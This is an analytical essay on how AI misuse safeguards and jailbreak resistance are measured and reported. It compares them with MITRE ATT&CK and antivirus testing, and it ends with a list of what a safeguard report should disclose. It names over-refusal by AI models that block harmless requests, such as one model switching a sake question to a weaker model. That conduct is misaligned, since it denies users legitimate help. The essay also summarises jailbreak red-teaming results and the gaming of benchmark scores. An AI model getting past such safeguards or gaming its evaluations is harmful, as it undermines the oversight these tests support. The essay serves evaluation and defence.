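
Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires that no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds tested can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that a model that fails lacks protection other companies already use, and that passing doesn't make a model secure. Both claims seem right. Hundreds of working jailbreaks prove a weakness, but a model that resists all 1,500 attacks tried has still not been tested against more than 100 million other combinations, or against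 attacks built in some other way.

The test's most important omission is attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues left out because running them on so many goals would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found this pattern with 7,826 harmful requests. The two models resisted most attacks, including nearly all the fixed disguises, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

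The two kinds of test gave very different results for GPT-5.5. In April, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak within six hours, but around the end of June, none of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations worked universally against the model. OpenAI's updates in between may explain part of the difference. Even so, a buyer who saw only FAR.AI's result would not have learned that experts had recently broken the model in a matter of hours.

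A model could also pass by refusing everything, since FAR.AI's test contains no harmless requests. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, when its classifiers still blocked almost all biology questions, and its outer safeguards stopped every plain harmful request in all five domains. GPT-5.6 Sol's outer safeguards stopped no more than 20% of the plain harmful requests on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats and left the rest for the model to refuse. The two models have the same score, but they may impose very different burdens on ordinary users. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave says he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented and was switched to a weaker model.

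FAR.AI plans to add major new models as they appear but doesn't seem to have published a ranking since July. The July results don't cover Fable 5.1 or the biology classifier that Anthropic introduced in August.

### What changes the price without changing the safeguard

The published cost of breaking a safeguard depends on the tester's mix of techniques, as an average catch rate does, and that mix can matter as much as the safeguard. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The expert mostly left out building blocks that do nothing or make an attack worse, while the random search kept including them. Adding more useless blocks to the random search would raise the estimated cost of breaking every model without making any of them safer.

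The dollar cost also depends on the developer's prices, so if a company halves what it charges for its model, an attacker pays half as much for the same search. The estimate assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and it counts only fees for using the model, not wages. Expert time counts labour but leaves out computing and the years the institute's team spent building its methods. At a hypothetical rate of $300 an hour, six hours on GPT-5.5 would cost $1,800 in labour.

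Account bans could make the search more expensive. In the invented example above, the attacker makes about 1,400 attempts to find one jailbreak, and most of them fail. If the developer closed an account after 50 blocked requests and each new account required a $100 deposit, the attacker would need more than 25 accounts, and the search would cost over $2,500 instead of $70. Gleave thinks bans are weak at present because resellers sell new accounts cheaply, so he proposes a minimum deposit.

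Some developers report how much effort they put into searching for jailbreaks, which doesn't measure how much effort an attacker needs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the company used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years on a single chip, and it probably helped the company find and close many gaps. But the total would be the same whether the search found a new jailbreak every day until the end or none in the last month, and the second result would justify much more confidence in the finished safeguard.

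Specialists who measure this effort disagree about how it will change. Davies said in December 2025 that developers were a long way from stopping dedicated attackers, who would keep improving. Gleave believed for most of a decade that attackers had the lasting advantage, but he now thinks defenders can have it, at least when a harmful task requires long and detailed help. The attacker then has to keep the model cooperative through thousands of words without triggering any monitor, which is much harder than getting one bad answer. He estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, whereas his team has never needed more than a few hours to break a model with downloadable weights. The institute's faster results on Fable 5 don't refute his estimate, because they were mostly answers to single questions. The jailbreak it developed for GPT-5.5 in six hours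 is harder to reconcile with his estimate, because it also worked on long tasks.

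## How computer security tests products technique by technique

Computer security companies were reporting results against named techniques long before AI developers did. Since 2018 MITRE, a US non-profit that runs some of its security programmes for the government, has replayed the attacks of known hacking groups against commercial products and published what each product detected. Vendors soon used these results to claim 100% detection, and MITRE has changed the tests several times since.

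### Replaying a known group's attack

The tests rely on ATT&CK, a catalogue of what real attackers have done, which MITRE introduced in 2015. Virkud, Inam and colleagues explain its three levels in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* A tactic is the attacker's goal at some stage of the attack, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a general way of achieving that goal. A procedure is what one group actually did, with its own tools and commands. The version they used in 2022 had 14 tactics and 191 techniques. The current version has 15 tactics, according to *MITRE ATT&CKとは* (三村, 2026).

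The ATT&CK Evaluations for large organizations test endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which watch a company's computers for signs of an intruder. In each round, MITRE chooses one or two attacker groups and recreates their typical attacks in a controlled network where the vendors' products are running. In the detection test, the attack runs to the end, and MITRE records what the product showed at every step. The 2022 round had five grades of detection. In the protection test, the product may intervene, and MITRE records where it stopped the attack.

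| Grade | What the product showed |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Telemetry | A record of the event, without judging it malicious |
| General | An alert that the event was malicious |
| Tactic | An alert that also gave the attacker's aim |
| Technique | An alert that gave both the aim and the method |

MITRE also marks detections that came late, or only after the vendor changed the product's settings. A telemetry record can help someone investigate a break-in later, but it doesn't warn anyone at the time. So a vendor who says its product "detected" a step may mean that the product raised a detailed alarm or wrote a line in a log.

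### From 174 results to 100%

MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* tells readers they will find no "scores, rankings, or ratings". Vendors supplied their own, and Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in advertisements, 12 of them to promote their Evaluations results.

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the first four rounds, which covered 37 vendors, 82 techniques and about 16,400 detections. In the 2020 round, MITRE imitated two groups, Carbanak and FIN7, in 20 steps with 174 substeps. CrowdStrike, one of the leading EDR vendors, announced 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps. The paper compared this claim with the published data, in which CrowdStrike's product missed 22 substeps entirely and detected the other 152 but raised no alarm for 88 of them.

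| What is counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that CrowdStrike counted as covered | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Substeps the product recorded | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| Recorded substeps that raised an alarm | 64 of 152 | 42% |
| All substeps that raised an alarm | 64 of 174 | 37% |

The claim may be literally true if CrowdStrike counted a step as covered whenever its product noticed any part of it. Steps in this round had about nine substeps on average. If each substep had an independent 37% chance of raising an alarm, the product would raise at least one alarm in

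1 − 0.63⁹ ≈ 98%

of steps. There is something to be said for counting this way, since one alarm may be enough for a security team to find the intruder. But a buyer who reads "100%" will hardly guess that the product raised no alarm for nearly two-thirds of what the attackers did. The undefined "case" in Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 leaves the same choice open.

Later claims were more specific. Palo Alto Networks wrote in 2025 that its product had achieved "100% technique-level detections" in the past two rounds, without delays or configuration changes. Technique-level is the highest grade, and delays and configuration changes are MITRE's two marks against a detection. This claim is therefore much stronger than CrowdStrike's, but the company still gave no false positive rate.

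A product can reach 100% by raising an alarm about everything. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, notes in *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that some ATT&CK techniques are as ordinary as opening a command window on a Unix computer, which administrators do all day. Forrester suspects that vendors who advertise 100% have shown only the results that suit them, switched on settings no real company could tolerate, or treated the test as a contest. In an earlier post, *MITRE ATT&CK Evals*, it argued that a customer may prefer a product that records common techniques without raising an alarm.

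### One procedure is not the whole technique

Even an honest perfect score covers only the procedures MITRE ran. In the 2020 round, every tested product recorded every use of the technique Archive Collected Data, in which attackers bundle files they have gathered. In the 2022 round, only one product in 30 recorded it. Shen and colleagues explain that attackers can carry out the same technique in completely different ways that require different kinds of detection. They conclude that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring coverage. A vendor who advertised full coverage of this technique based on the 2020 test would probably have been wrong about the next attack, just as a developer can be wrong about a filter that stops a jailbreak but misses a reworded version.

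Coverage can mean even less when it comes from a product's own list of rules. Virkud and colleagues examined the detection rules of three commercial products, which are labelled with the techniques they are meant to detect. Depending on the product, 48–55% of ATT&CK's techniques had at least one rule. Without the rules for low and medium risks, which security teams are less likely to act on, the range fell to 25–26%. About one in ten covered techniques had only one rule, while one product had 142 rules for a single technique. A coverage chart would show either kind of technique as one filled square.

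The team also found 37 specific threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two of the rule sets named. Vendors often gave the same threat different technique labels, and the researchers thought the different choices equally valid. Comparing the techniques that two products report covering therefore doesn't reliably show whether they detect the same attacks.

A vendor shouldn't aim to cover every technique. Fifty-three of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Some of these happen outside the customer's computers, some can't be recognized without knowing the customer's business, and MITRE warns that detecting others would produce many false positives.

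MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense developed an alternative that rates each detection by how hard it is for an attacker to evade. A rule that matches a particular file name would rate low, because an attacker can easily change the name. In February 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) also published a method for "ambiguous techniques", which scores how confident a defender can be that an event is malicious and identifies the minimum records needed to tell.

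### Steps taken out of context

Shen and colleagues also criticize MITRE for grading steps one at a time, because a step that looks harmless alone may be obviously malicious when seen with the steps before it. They reconstructed the attacks from the 2022 round as diagrams showing which step led to which. For 25 of the 30 products, the recorded steps were enough to piece together the attack on each computer the product could monitor.

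The protection tests suggest that this context matters. In two tests that each followed an attack from its start, 21 of 22 products eventually blocked it. MITRE then took steps that had formed one continuous attack in the detection test and ran them as four separate protection tests. The share of products that blocked them fell to 73%, 55% and 68% in three of these tests. The hardest test had two steps, both of which copied system information as an administrator might.

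A product that let those two steps through may have been right to do so. Forrester argued in 2024, about similar short tests, that some actions shouldn't be blocked in isolation. We can't tell whether 55% reflects a weakness or a reasonable choice not to block without knowing how often each product would also have blocked real administrators.

The reanalysis is less convincing about progress over time. Shen and colleagues see industry-wide improvement in the average share of recorded steps that raised an alarm, which rose from 69.8% in the 2020 round to 85.5% in 2022, but the two rounds imitated different attackers. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, warns against using the tests to track performance from year to year for that reason, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

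### Adding harmless activity

The first four rounds produced no data on false positives, which Shen and colleagues call an important gap. MITRE filled it in the 2024 round by mixing harmless activity into the tests and recording which products raised alarms about it. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) reports 20 such activities in the detection phase and 30 in the protection phase, all imitating normal business. MITRE also began publishing how many alerts each product produced, because some vendors had issued thousands in a single scenario.

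"Some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates," William Booth, who ran the evaluations, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*. On this test, those vendors' products did worse than flagging activity at random. They might do better in an ordinary office, because MITRE chose the harmless activities in the test, and these needn't resemble a typical day's work.

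Counting false alarms also changed what vendors advertise. After the 2025 round, CrowdStrike claimed "100% detection, 100% protection, and zero false positives", as reposted in SecuritySenses' *CrowdStrike Leads the Way in the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*. This claim is far more informative than the company's earlier one, because it would be false for a product that flagged everything. The sample is still small, though. If the 2025 round had 50 harmless activities, as the 2024 round did, a product that flagged none of them could have an underlying false positive rate of almost 6%. A large company's computers produce far more than 50 harmless events a day.

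### Vendors leave

As the tests became harder, fewer vendors took part. According to Techzine, there were about 30 in 2022 and in the following round, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks announced that they would skip the 2025 round. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, said the company wanted to put its resources into its own security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave similar reasons.

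Others suspected further reasons. Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine that participating takes a lot of staff time, that MITRE makes the test harder each year and doesn't always "get the balance quite right", and that a forum where vendors helped set the test's goals had lapsed. A product manager at another vendor pointed to the new count of alerts and the addition of cloud systems. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spent heavily on publicity instead of security, though CrowdStrike itself took part that year and advertised its perfect score.

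Some vendors may have stayed out because they didn't want their false alarms counted. The timing fits, since participation fell by about a third in the round that introduced the harmless activity, and MITRE Engenuity had listed "Background Noise" as a new feature when it invited vendors to join. But this doesn't explain every absence. CrowdStrike skipped 2024, and a Reddit user who claimed to work there suggested that the test came too soon after the company's worldwide outage that July. Palo Alto Networks says it already had two perfect results when it left. One guess is that it left because a third would have helped it little and a worse result could have hurt it.

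Results are also harder to interpret when vendors drop out. If those who expect to do badly stay away, the average score rises without any product getting better. MITRE publishes every participant's results but has none for absent vendors.

MITRE has tried to win vendors back. It promised them more dialogue for the 2026 round, and in February it set up an advisory council for ATT&CK. The council's members come from companies including Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, according to MITRE (2026). By early December 2026, MITRE didn't appear to have published that round's results. It had released the previous two rounds' results on December 11, 2024 and December 10, 2025.

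CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have meanwhile joined a rival test called PIVOT, run by the British company SE Labs (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). PIVOT follows each attack from start to finish and separates products that noticed the attack from those that stopped it before it did much harm. Analysts from the research firms Forrester and Gartner will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes its results in January 2027.

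### Freezing an antivirus product

Antivirus testers developed the retrospective test to measure protection against attacks a vendor hasn't yet seen. They stop a product from updating on a certain date, then expose it to malware that appeared afterwards. WeLiveSecurity (2008) describes an early example by the testing organization AV-Comparatives, which froze 16 products on August 4 and tested them on samples collected during the rest of the month.

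AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2014* (2014) froze products on March 7 and collected 1,200 new and widespread samples. The testers kept only one sample per variant so that vendors could check the results in reasonable time, which also prevented a product from raising its score by recognizing many near-copies of one program. If a product didn't recognize a sample, the testers ran the sample to see whether the product would stop it. Four of the 13 results show how much products differed.

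| Product | Blocked | Left to the user | Missed | Score | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 1,180 | 0 | 20 | 98% | Few |
| eScan | 851 | 348 | 1 | 85% | Few |
| Microsoft | 900 | 0 | 300 | 75% | Very few |
| AhnLab | 687 | 0 | 513 | 57% | Many |

AhnLab blocked the fewest samples and still had many false alarms, so the testers could rule out caution about flagging files as the reason for its misses. The scores also depend on AV-Comparatives' convention of giving a product half a point when it asked the user what to do. eScan would have scored 71% with no points for those cases and 99.9% with full points. Because the testers published all three counts, readers who disagree with the convention can recalculate the score.

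Vendors objected that the test cut their products off from the internet, where newer information might have helped. The testers called this a marketing excuse, because some products that rely on online information still missed a number of the samples weeks later. A connection therefore would not have solved the problem, but connected customers may still have been better protected than the scores indicate. A retrospective score estimates protection in the interval before an update arrives, so readers need to know how long that interval was. AV-Comparatives' *Retrospective / Proactive Test August 2011* (2011) similarly says that when vendors advertised much higher rates than the testers found, those rates might be genuine for a different test period and set of samples.

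AV-Comparatives' *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* lists tests only up to 2015. These tests took a lot of work, and AV-Comparatives ran them only when enough vendors volunteered.

### Disclosing how a test was run

Arguments about unfair tests led vendors and testers to agree on rules through the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO). Its first principles, as eWeek reported, required testers to confirm that their samples were malicious and to be open about their methods. The 2017 draft of AMTSO's formal standard, *Testing Protocol Standards for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions*, specifies what testers and vendors must tell each other and how, in both public and private tests. AMTSO's members approved version 1.2 in June 2019.

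Under the standard, a tester writes a test plan with a set structure. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (January 2026) follows AMTSO's template and refers to version 1.3. Writing the plan beforehand makes it harder for a tester to change the rules after seeing the scores, and gives a vendor who dislikes its result specific rules to dispute.

The standard regulates how people conduct and explain a test, but it doesn't ensure that the test is difficult. A tester could comply fully while using malware that every product already recognizes, though compliance would give others a chance to notice.

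### Where the comparison with AI safeguards fails

Malware does its damage by running, so a tester can put a sample on a spare computer and watch what happens. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016) recommends this as more realistic than scanning files. If the sample takes over the machine, the product has failed, and testers will rarely disagree about that. When a jailbroken model answers a question, nothing observable happens, so the result depends on a grader, and graders can disagree widely, as they did in Gao's comparison.

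Testing against ATT&CK is closer to testing AI safeguards than antivirus testing is, because the same action, such as copying system files or opening a command window, can be part of an attack or ordinary work. MITRE's testers know which it is because they carried out both the attack and the harmless activity themselves. A tester who sends a dual-use question to an AI model has no comparable way to know whether it should count as harmful.

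Jailbreaks are also harder to collect than malware. Malware ends up on victims' computers, where security companies can find it, and AV-Comparatives gathered 1,200 new samples shortly after its freezing date. Many jailbreaks exist only in an attacker's notes and the developer's logs. A jailbreak for a hosted model may also stop working once the developer changes the model, and outsiders can't restore the old version, whereas a tester can reinstall the version of Windows that an old virus attacked.

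The same problem rules out an independent retrospective test of most commercial AI safeguards. AV-Comparatives could freeze an antivirus product without the vendor's consent by disconnecting a computer from the internet. But only the developer can freeze a classifier that runs on the developer's servers, and an outsider usually can't tell whether it changed during a test. Open-source filters are an exception, since anyone can download a version and keep it. Government institutes and hired testers sometimes get closer access to the others, on terms the developer agrees to, but everyone else has to use an ordinary account and risk a ban.

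## What a safeguard report should state

Outsiders who can't freeze or inspect a commercial safeguard have to judge it largely from what its developer reports. In September 2026, Wu, Zhang and Yu argued that such evidence can prove weakness much more easily than strength. One successful attack is enough to show that harmful help remains available, but a good score on one test can't show that little of it remains, because the score covers only the attacks in that test.

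A simple bound shows how much the untested attacks matter. Suppose a test represents a share v of the attacks that people will actually try, and the safeguard misses a share m of those. If nobody knows how it handles the rest, its overall miss rate could be anywhere from

vm to vm + (1 − v)

With v = 90% and m = 1%, the range is 0.9% to 10.9%. With v = 50% and the same m, it is 0.5% to 50.5%. Running more attempts of the same kind improves the estimate of m but doesn't change v. Nobody can measure v in advance, because attackers can switch to techniques the test left out.

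An earlier paper from the same group, *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, explains why some harmful help may remain however good the classifier is. A safeguard has to decide whether to answer a request before anyone uses the answer, and an attacker can imitate a legitimate user's request and conversation history. If the imitation is exact, a safeguard that answers 95% of defenders' requests to repair code will also answer 95% of the same requests from attackers. So if a developer reports a 99% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate for dual-use requests, the attackers in its test can't have imitated legitimate users very well. The paper concludes that trusted credentials can improve safeguards because they are hard to copy.

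The system a developer tests can also differ from the one people use. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 published enough for an outsider to trace a safety evaluation all the way to the system people use. For similar reasons, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) objects to judging a deployed system by a model's scores on fixed inputs.

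*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) matches kinds of evidence to the strongest claim each can support. A demonstration shows only that something is possible, which is enough to prove that a jailbreak exists. A controlled benchmark supports a comparison between systems under its own conditions, if the tester uses a fixed dataset, includes a baseline, repeats the runs and discloses the configuration. Anthropic didn't publish a baseline or the number of runs with its 99% figure for Fable 5, so outsiders can't use it even to compare systems.

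### What existing standards ask for

Several proposals already tell developers what to document, though they were written for different purposes.

| Proposal | Subject | What the developer provides | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's principles (2025) | Safeguards against misuse | Goals, safeguards, evidence, plans for checks after release, and a justification | The developer and outside assessors |
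| Example safety case (2025) | Safeguards against misuse | An argument that leads from attackers' effort to expected harm | Whoever decides on release |
| STREAM (2025) | Tests of chemical and biological capabilities | Test design, grading, results, baselines and interpretation | The public |
| EU code of practice (2025) | The most capable general-purpose models | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | The EU's AI Office |

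The institute's principles start with what the safeguards have to achieve, including which attackers they have to stop. A developer then has to explain why its evidence is enough to show that they do. This order makes it harder to run a convenient test and decide afterwards what it proves.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the published example, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer puts that estimate into a model of how many attackers would give up and how much harm the others would do, and can update the result during deployment, for instance when someone finds a faster jailbreak. The approach directly addresses the question a catch rate leaves open, but it needs hard-to-check assumptions about how many attackers there are and how persistent they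 are.

STREAM, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is the most useful on the details of a test. It covers what threat the test represents, how the testers built and graded it, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. Because it addresses what a model can do, a version for safeguards would also need items on false positives and attackers who adapt.

The EU code has the most legal weight because signing it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. But most of the detail goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* that if a law such as the AI Act requires an evaluation without specifying what counts as valid evidence, developers can choose the prompts, grader and threshold that support their claim.

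### The same answers, scored five ways

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much those choices matter. They took five safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and scoring method (the grader, its instructions and the cutoff for calling an answer unsafe). They gave every set of prompts to 13 open models and scored the answers with all five methods. Each model answered each prompt only once, so any difference between scores for the same answers came from the scoring method.

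The table shows the average results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scoring method | What counts as unsafe | Answers called unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing, not a refusal | About 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 on a five-point scale of breaking a policy | About 29% |
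| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

A developer could therefore report that 3% or 88% of the same answers were safe, depending on the grader. The 97% unsafe rate is partly due to an old, small grading model that labeled almost everything unsafe, including answers to other benchmarks' prompts. Even without that model, the highest unsafe rate is nearly four times the lowest.

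Across the whole study, changing the scoring method moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The typical standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scoring methods and 9.9 for prompts, and scoring had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because their sample was small. They also can't tell how much of the effect comes from the grading model and how much from its instructions or cutoff.

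The rankings of models changed as well, mostly in the middle. Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest models, while a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions. The benchmarks' rankings agreed fairly well for fraud (a correlation of 0.84) but poorly for privacy (0.29). The scoring methods disagreed about whether some privacy answers were harmful, and many of these answers explained how something harmful works without giving instructions. Such answers are also common in cybersecurity, so a company that buys a model partly for its cybersecurity safeguards should want to know the grader's rules.

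Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend publishing the grader's model and version, its settings and instructions, the scale and cutoff, and how well it agrees with people. The cutoff matters because studies use different ones. Wan and colleagues counted an answer as harmful from 3 upwards on a five-point scale, whereas Khan and Hadfield-Menell started at 4. Developers should also list the scoring methods they tried and didn't use. Without that list, readers can't know whether a developer tried five graders and reported only the most favorable result.

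### Ten things to report

An outsider would need the following information to judge a claim that a safeguard is strong. None of it requires publishing the attacks.

- *The harm covered and how severe it is.* *FUSE* (2026) reports how often a model refuses separately from how harmful its remaining answers are, and multiplies the share it doesn't refuse by their average harm. By that calculation, a model that refuses 90% of requests, with an average harm of 80 out of 100 for the rest, scores 8. One that refuses only 80%, with an average harm of 20, scores 4 and is the safer of the two. (These numbers are invented.) A developer could state a level on Anthropic's severity scale or a later common one, and explain why it chose that level.

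- *The technique and its variants.* A developer should describe which requests belong to the technique and which don't, what counts as one attempt, and what counts as a block. *FUSE* found that some services silently dropped requests, at a rate of up to 78.6%, and a tester who counts only written refusals would miss those. For variants, readers need to know how many there were, who wrote them, and whether the safeguard's developers had seen similar ones.

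- *The number of attempts and the interval.* The report should say how many attempts were independent and how often the tester repeated each prompt. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, calculate the probability that a model's possible answers to a prompt include a harmful one within a set length, and find that it can be substantial even when the answer a tester happens to see is a refusal. A tester who tries each prompt only once can therefore overlook prompts that often work.

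- *The system version and the result without the safeguard.* Bayoumi and colleagues show why the baseline matters. With their defence in place, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 48 of 100 requests to Qwen, compared with 72 without it. On Llama the defence cut success from 47.7% to 11.7%. It therefore removed a third of the successful attacks on one model and three-quarters on the other.

- *What the attackers knew, how many attempts they had and what they could spend.* *The Same Zero* (2026) argues that two defences with an attack success rate of 0% can offer very different protection. One defence for AI agents relies on the platform's records of where information came from and what the user confirmed. No attack succeeded while those records were accurate, but 8.8% did when attackers could forge 10% of the confirmations. The zero is useful only to a company that knows its records are hard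 to forge.

- *The grader and its errors.* Accuracy on ordinary text isn't enough, because a grader can be good at the wrong task. One of the graders that Wan and colleagues tried looks for toxic language, and it flagged none of the 48 answers that a person had labelled as successful attacks. Most of those answers gave harmful instructions politely. A developer should have people label a sample of answers from the same test and report how many harmful ones the grader missed, as well as how many harmless ones it flagged.

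- *False positives, by group of user.* In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), four models' results on disguised harmful requests were within 8 percentage points of each other, but their results on harmless requests in the same disguise spanned two-thirds of the possible range. A single average would also hide a classifier that rarely affects most people and constantly interrupts biologists. Bayoumi and colleagues compared benefit and cost directly. On Qwen, each extra percentage point of harmless requests refused bought an 11.7-point drop in attack success for their simplest measure, but only a 2.9-point drop for the full defence.

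- *The worst result as well as the average.* Developers can't always guess where the worst result will be. Koyejo (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, and 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data, the opposite of what most people would expect.

- *Who tested, and on what terms.* *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that developers choose the risk categories, set the thresholds and then decide that their own safeguards are sufficient. An outside tester helps only if it has some freedom to choose the attacks and publish bad results. The report should say who paid, how long the testers had, what access they got, and what the developer could remove from their findings.

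- *The date, and any retest after a change.* FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model worked without modification on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An old attack can therefore be an inexpensive and revealing test of a new version. Graders change too. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) examined a safety leaderboard for models that control robots and found that, after a fix to a faulty grader, nobody had re-scored 26 of the 30 entries.

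The lowest of many catch rates is partly due to bad luck. Suppose a tester divides 1,000 attempts into 20 groups of 50, and the safeguard's true catch rate is 99% for every group. There is still about an 85% chance that at least one group will have two or more misses, which puts its measured catch rate at 96% or lower. A tester who finds a weak group should therefore test it again with new attempts and report both results.

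A report can state much of this in a sentence or two. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, make it easy to see what their figures don't cover. They state that they tested three small models on 50 prompts, didn't repeat the full experiment, and used a grader they hadn't checked against human judgment in this setting. They add that some of their attacks used the same model that graded the results, and they claim no statistical significance.

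### Two reports behind the same 99%

The two reports below and all the numbers in them are invented. In both, the developer could truthfully write, as Anthropic did, that its new classifier blocks the specific reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead, as with Fable 5.

| What the developer states | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
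| Harm and severity | Finding and exploiting flaws in code the user supplies; second-lowest of five levels | The same |
| Technique | Any request to repair code that ends up revealing its flaws | The exact prompts first reported, applied to new code |
| Attempts blocked, with 95% interval | 1,990 of 2,000: 99.5% (99.1–99.7%) | 249 of 250: 99.6% (97.8–99.9%) |
| Variants blocked | 1,920 of 2,000: 96% | 610 of 1,000: 61% |
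| Least-blocked group of variants, after a retest | 90% | 15% |
| Version tested | The one on sale | A trial version with a lower blocking threshold |
| Attempts on the original technique that got harmful help without the classifier | 78% | 78% |
| The same with the classifier, counting the weaker model's answers | 0.7% | 60% |
| Goals reached by experts who knew how the classifier worked, with 50 attempts each | 4 of 100 | 48 of 100 |
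| Harmful answers the grader missed | 4% | 15% |
| Harmless requests blocked, all users | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests blocked, security staff | 1% | 30% |
| Testers | An outside laboratory, free to publish | The developer's own staff |
| Dates | July, repeated in September after an update | July, with two updates since and no retest |

Report B's catch rate on the original technique is slightly higher, but its safeguard is much weaker. Its classifier appears to have learned particular wording, since it misses 39% of the variants. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker model usually provides the harmful help anyway. The share of attempts that produced harmful help fell only from 78% to 60%, and the grader missed 15% of harmful answers. If the grader missed them equally often with and without the classifier and made no other mistakes, the true figures would be about 92% and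 71%.

Report A supports the conclusion that the classifier stops nearly all ordinary uses of the technique and makes adaptive attacks much less likely to succeed. Other techniques may still work, and with four successes in 100 goals, the true success rate could be nearly 10%. A customer who needs protection against one determined expert might still want another layer.

Even so, the developer in report A may have been wrong to add the classifier. If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, as Anthropic argued about Amazon's finding, the classifier prevents little harm, and security staff lose 1% of their legitimate requests. The developer in report B would find its classifier harder to defend, however severe the harm, because it interrupts nearly a third of security staff's legitimate requests and most attackers still get the help.

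A reader can notice the difference without seeing all 14 rows. The result that includes the weaker model's answers would alone raise serious doubts about report B, and a developer can publish it without describing the attack. Customers could use the false positive rate for security staff to judge whether their own employees could work with the product.

### Does disclosure help attackers?

Developers have good reason to worry that a detailed report could guide attackers. A list of catch rates by language would show attackers which language to try first, and the exact number of blocks that leads to a ban would show them when to stop. The wording of successful attacks is the most sensitive detail. But an attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of attempts, the date of the test, the grader's error rate or the share of harmless requests blocked.

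A public report could give the worst catch rate without naming the technique or language behind it. The developer would keep the details private until it had fixed the weakness, then publish more. If it couldn't fix the weakness, it could at least state how severe it is and that it remains. Customers would know their protection was incomplete, but attackers would also learn there was a weakness to find.

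Secrecy protects some safeguards better than others. Hiding a classifier's threshold may slow an attacker who has to find it by trial and error. Secrecy does much less for a safeguard that attackers can get past by imitating legitimate requests, because they can find examples in conversations and textbooks. A developer that relies on secrecy should test what happens when an attacker knows the secret and report the result, even if only to auditors.

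### When scores become targets

A standard list of figures can encourage developers to improve the figures instead of the safeguard. The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* compares this with Volkswagen's emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their pollution, then emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. A developer could get a similar result with less deliberate cheating, by training its classifier on the public test attacks and leaving the rest of its work until later.

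Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* points out that a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a small trial before committing. Regulators, by contrast, often have to rely on evidence from before a release, and companies optimize for whatever regulators measure. Regulators therefore need evidence that others can compare and challenge.

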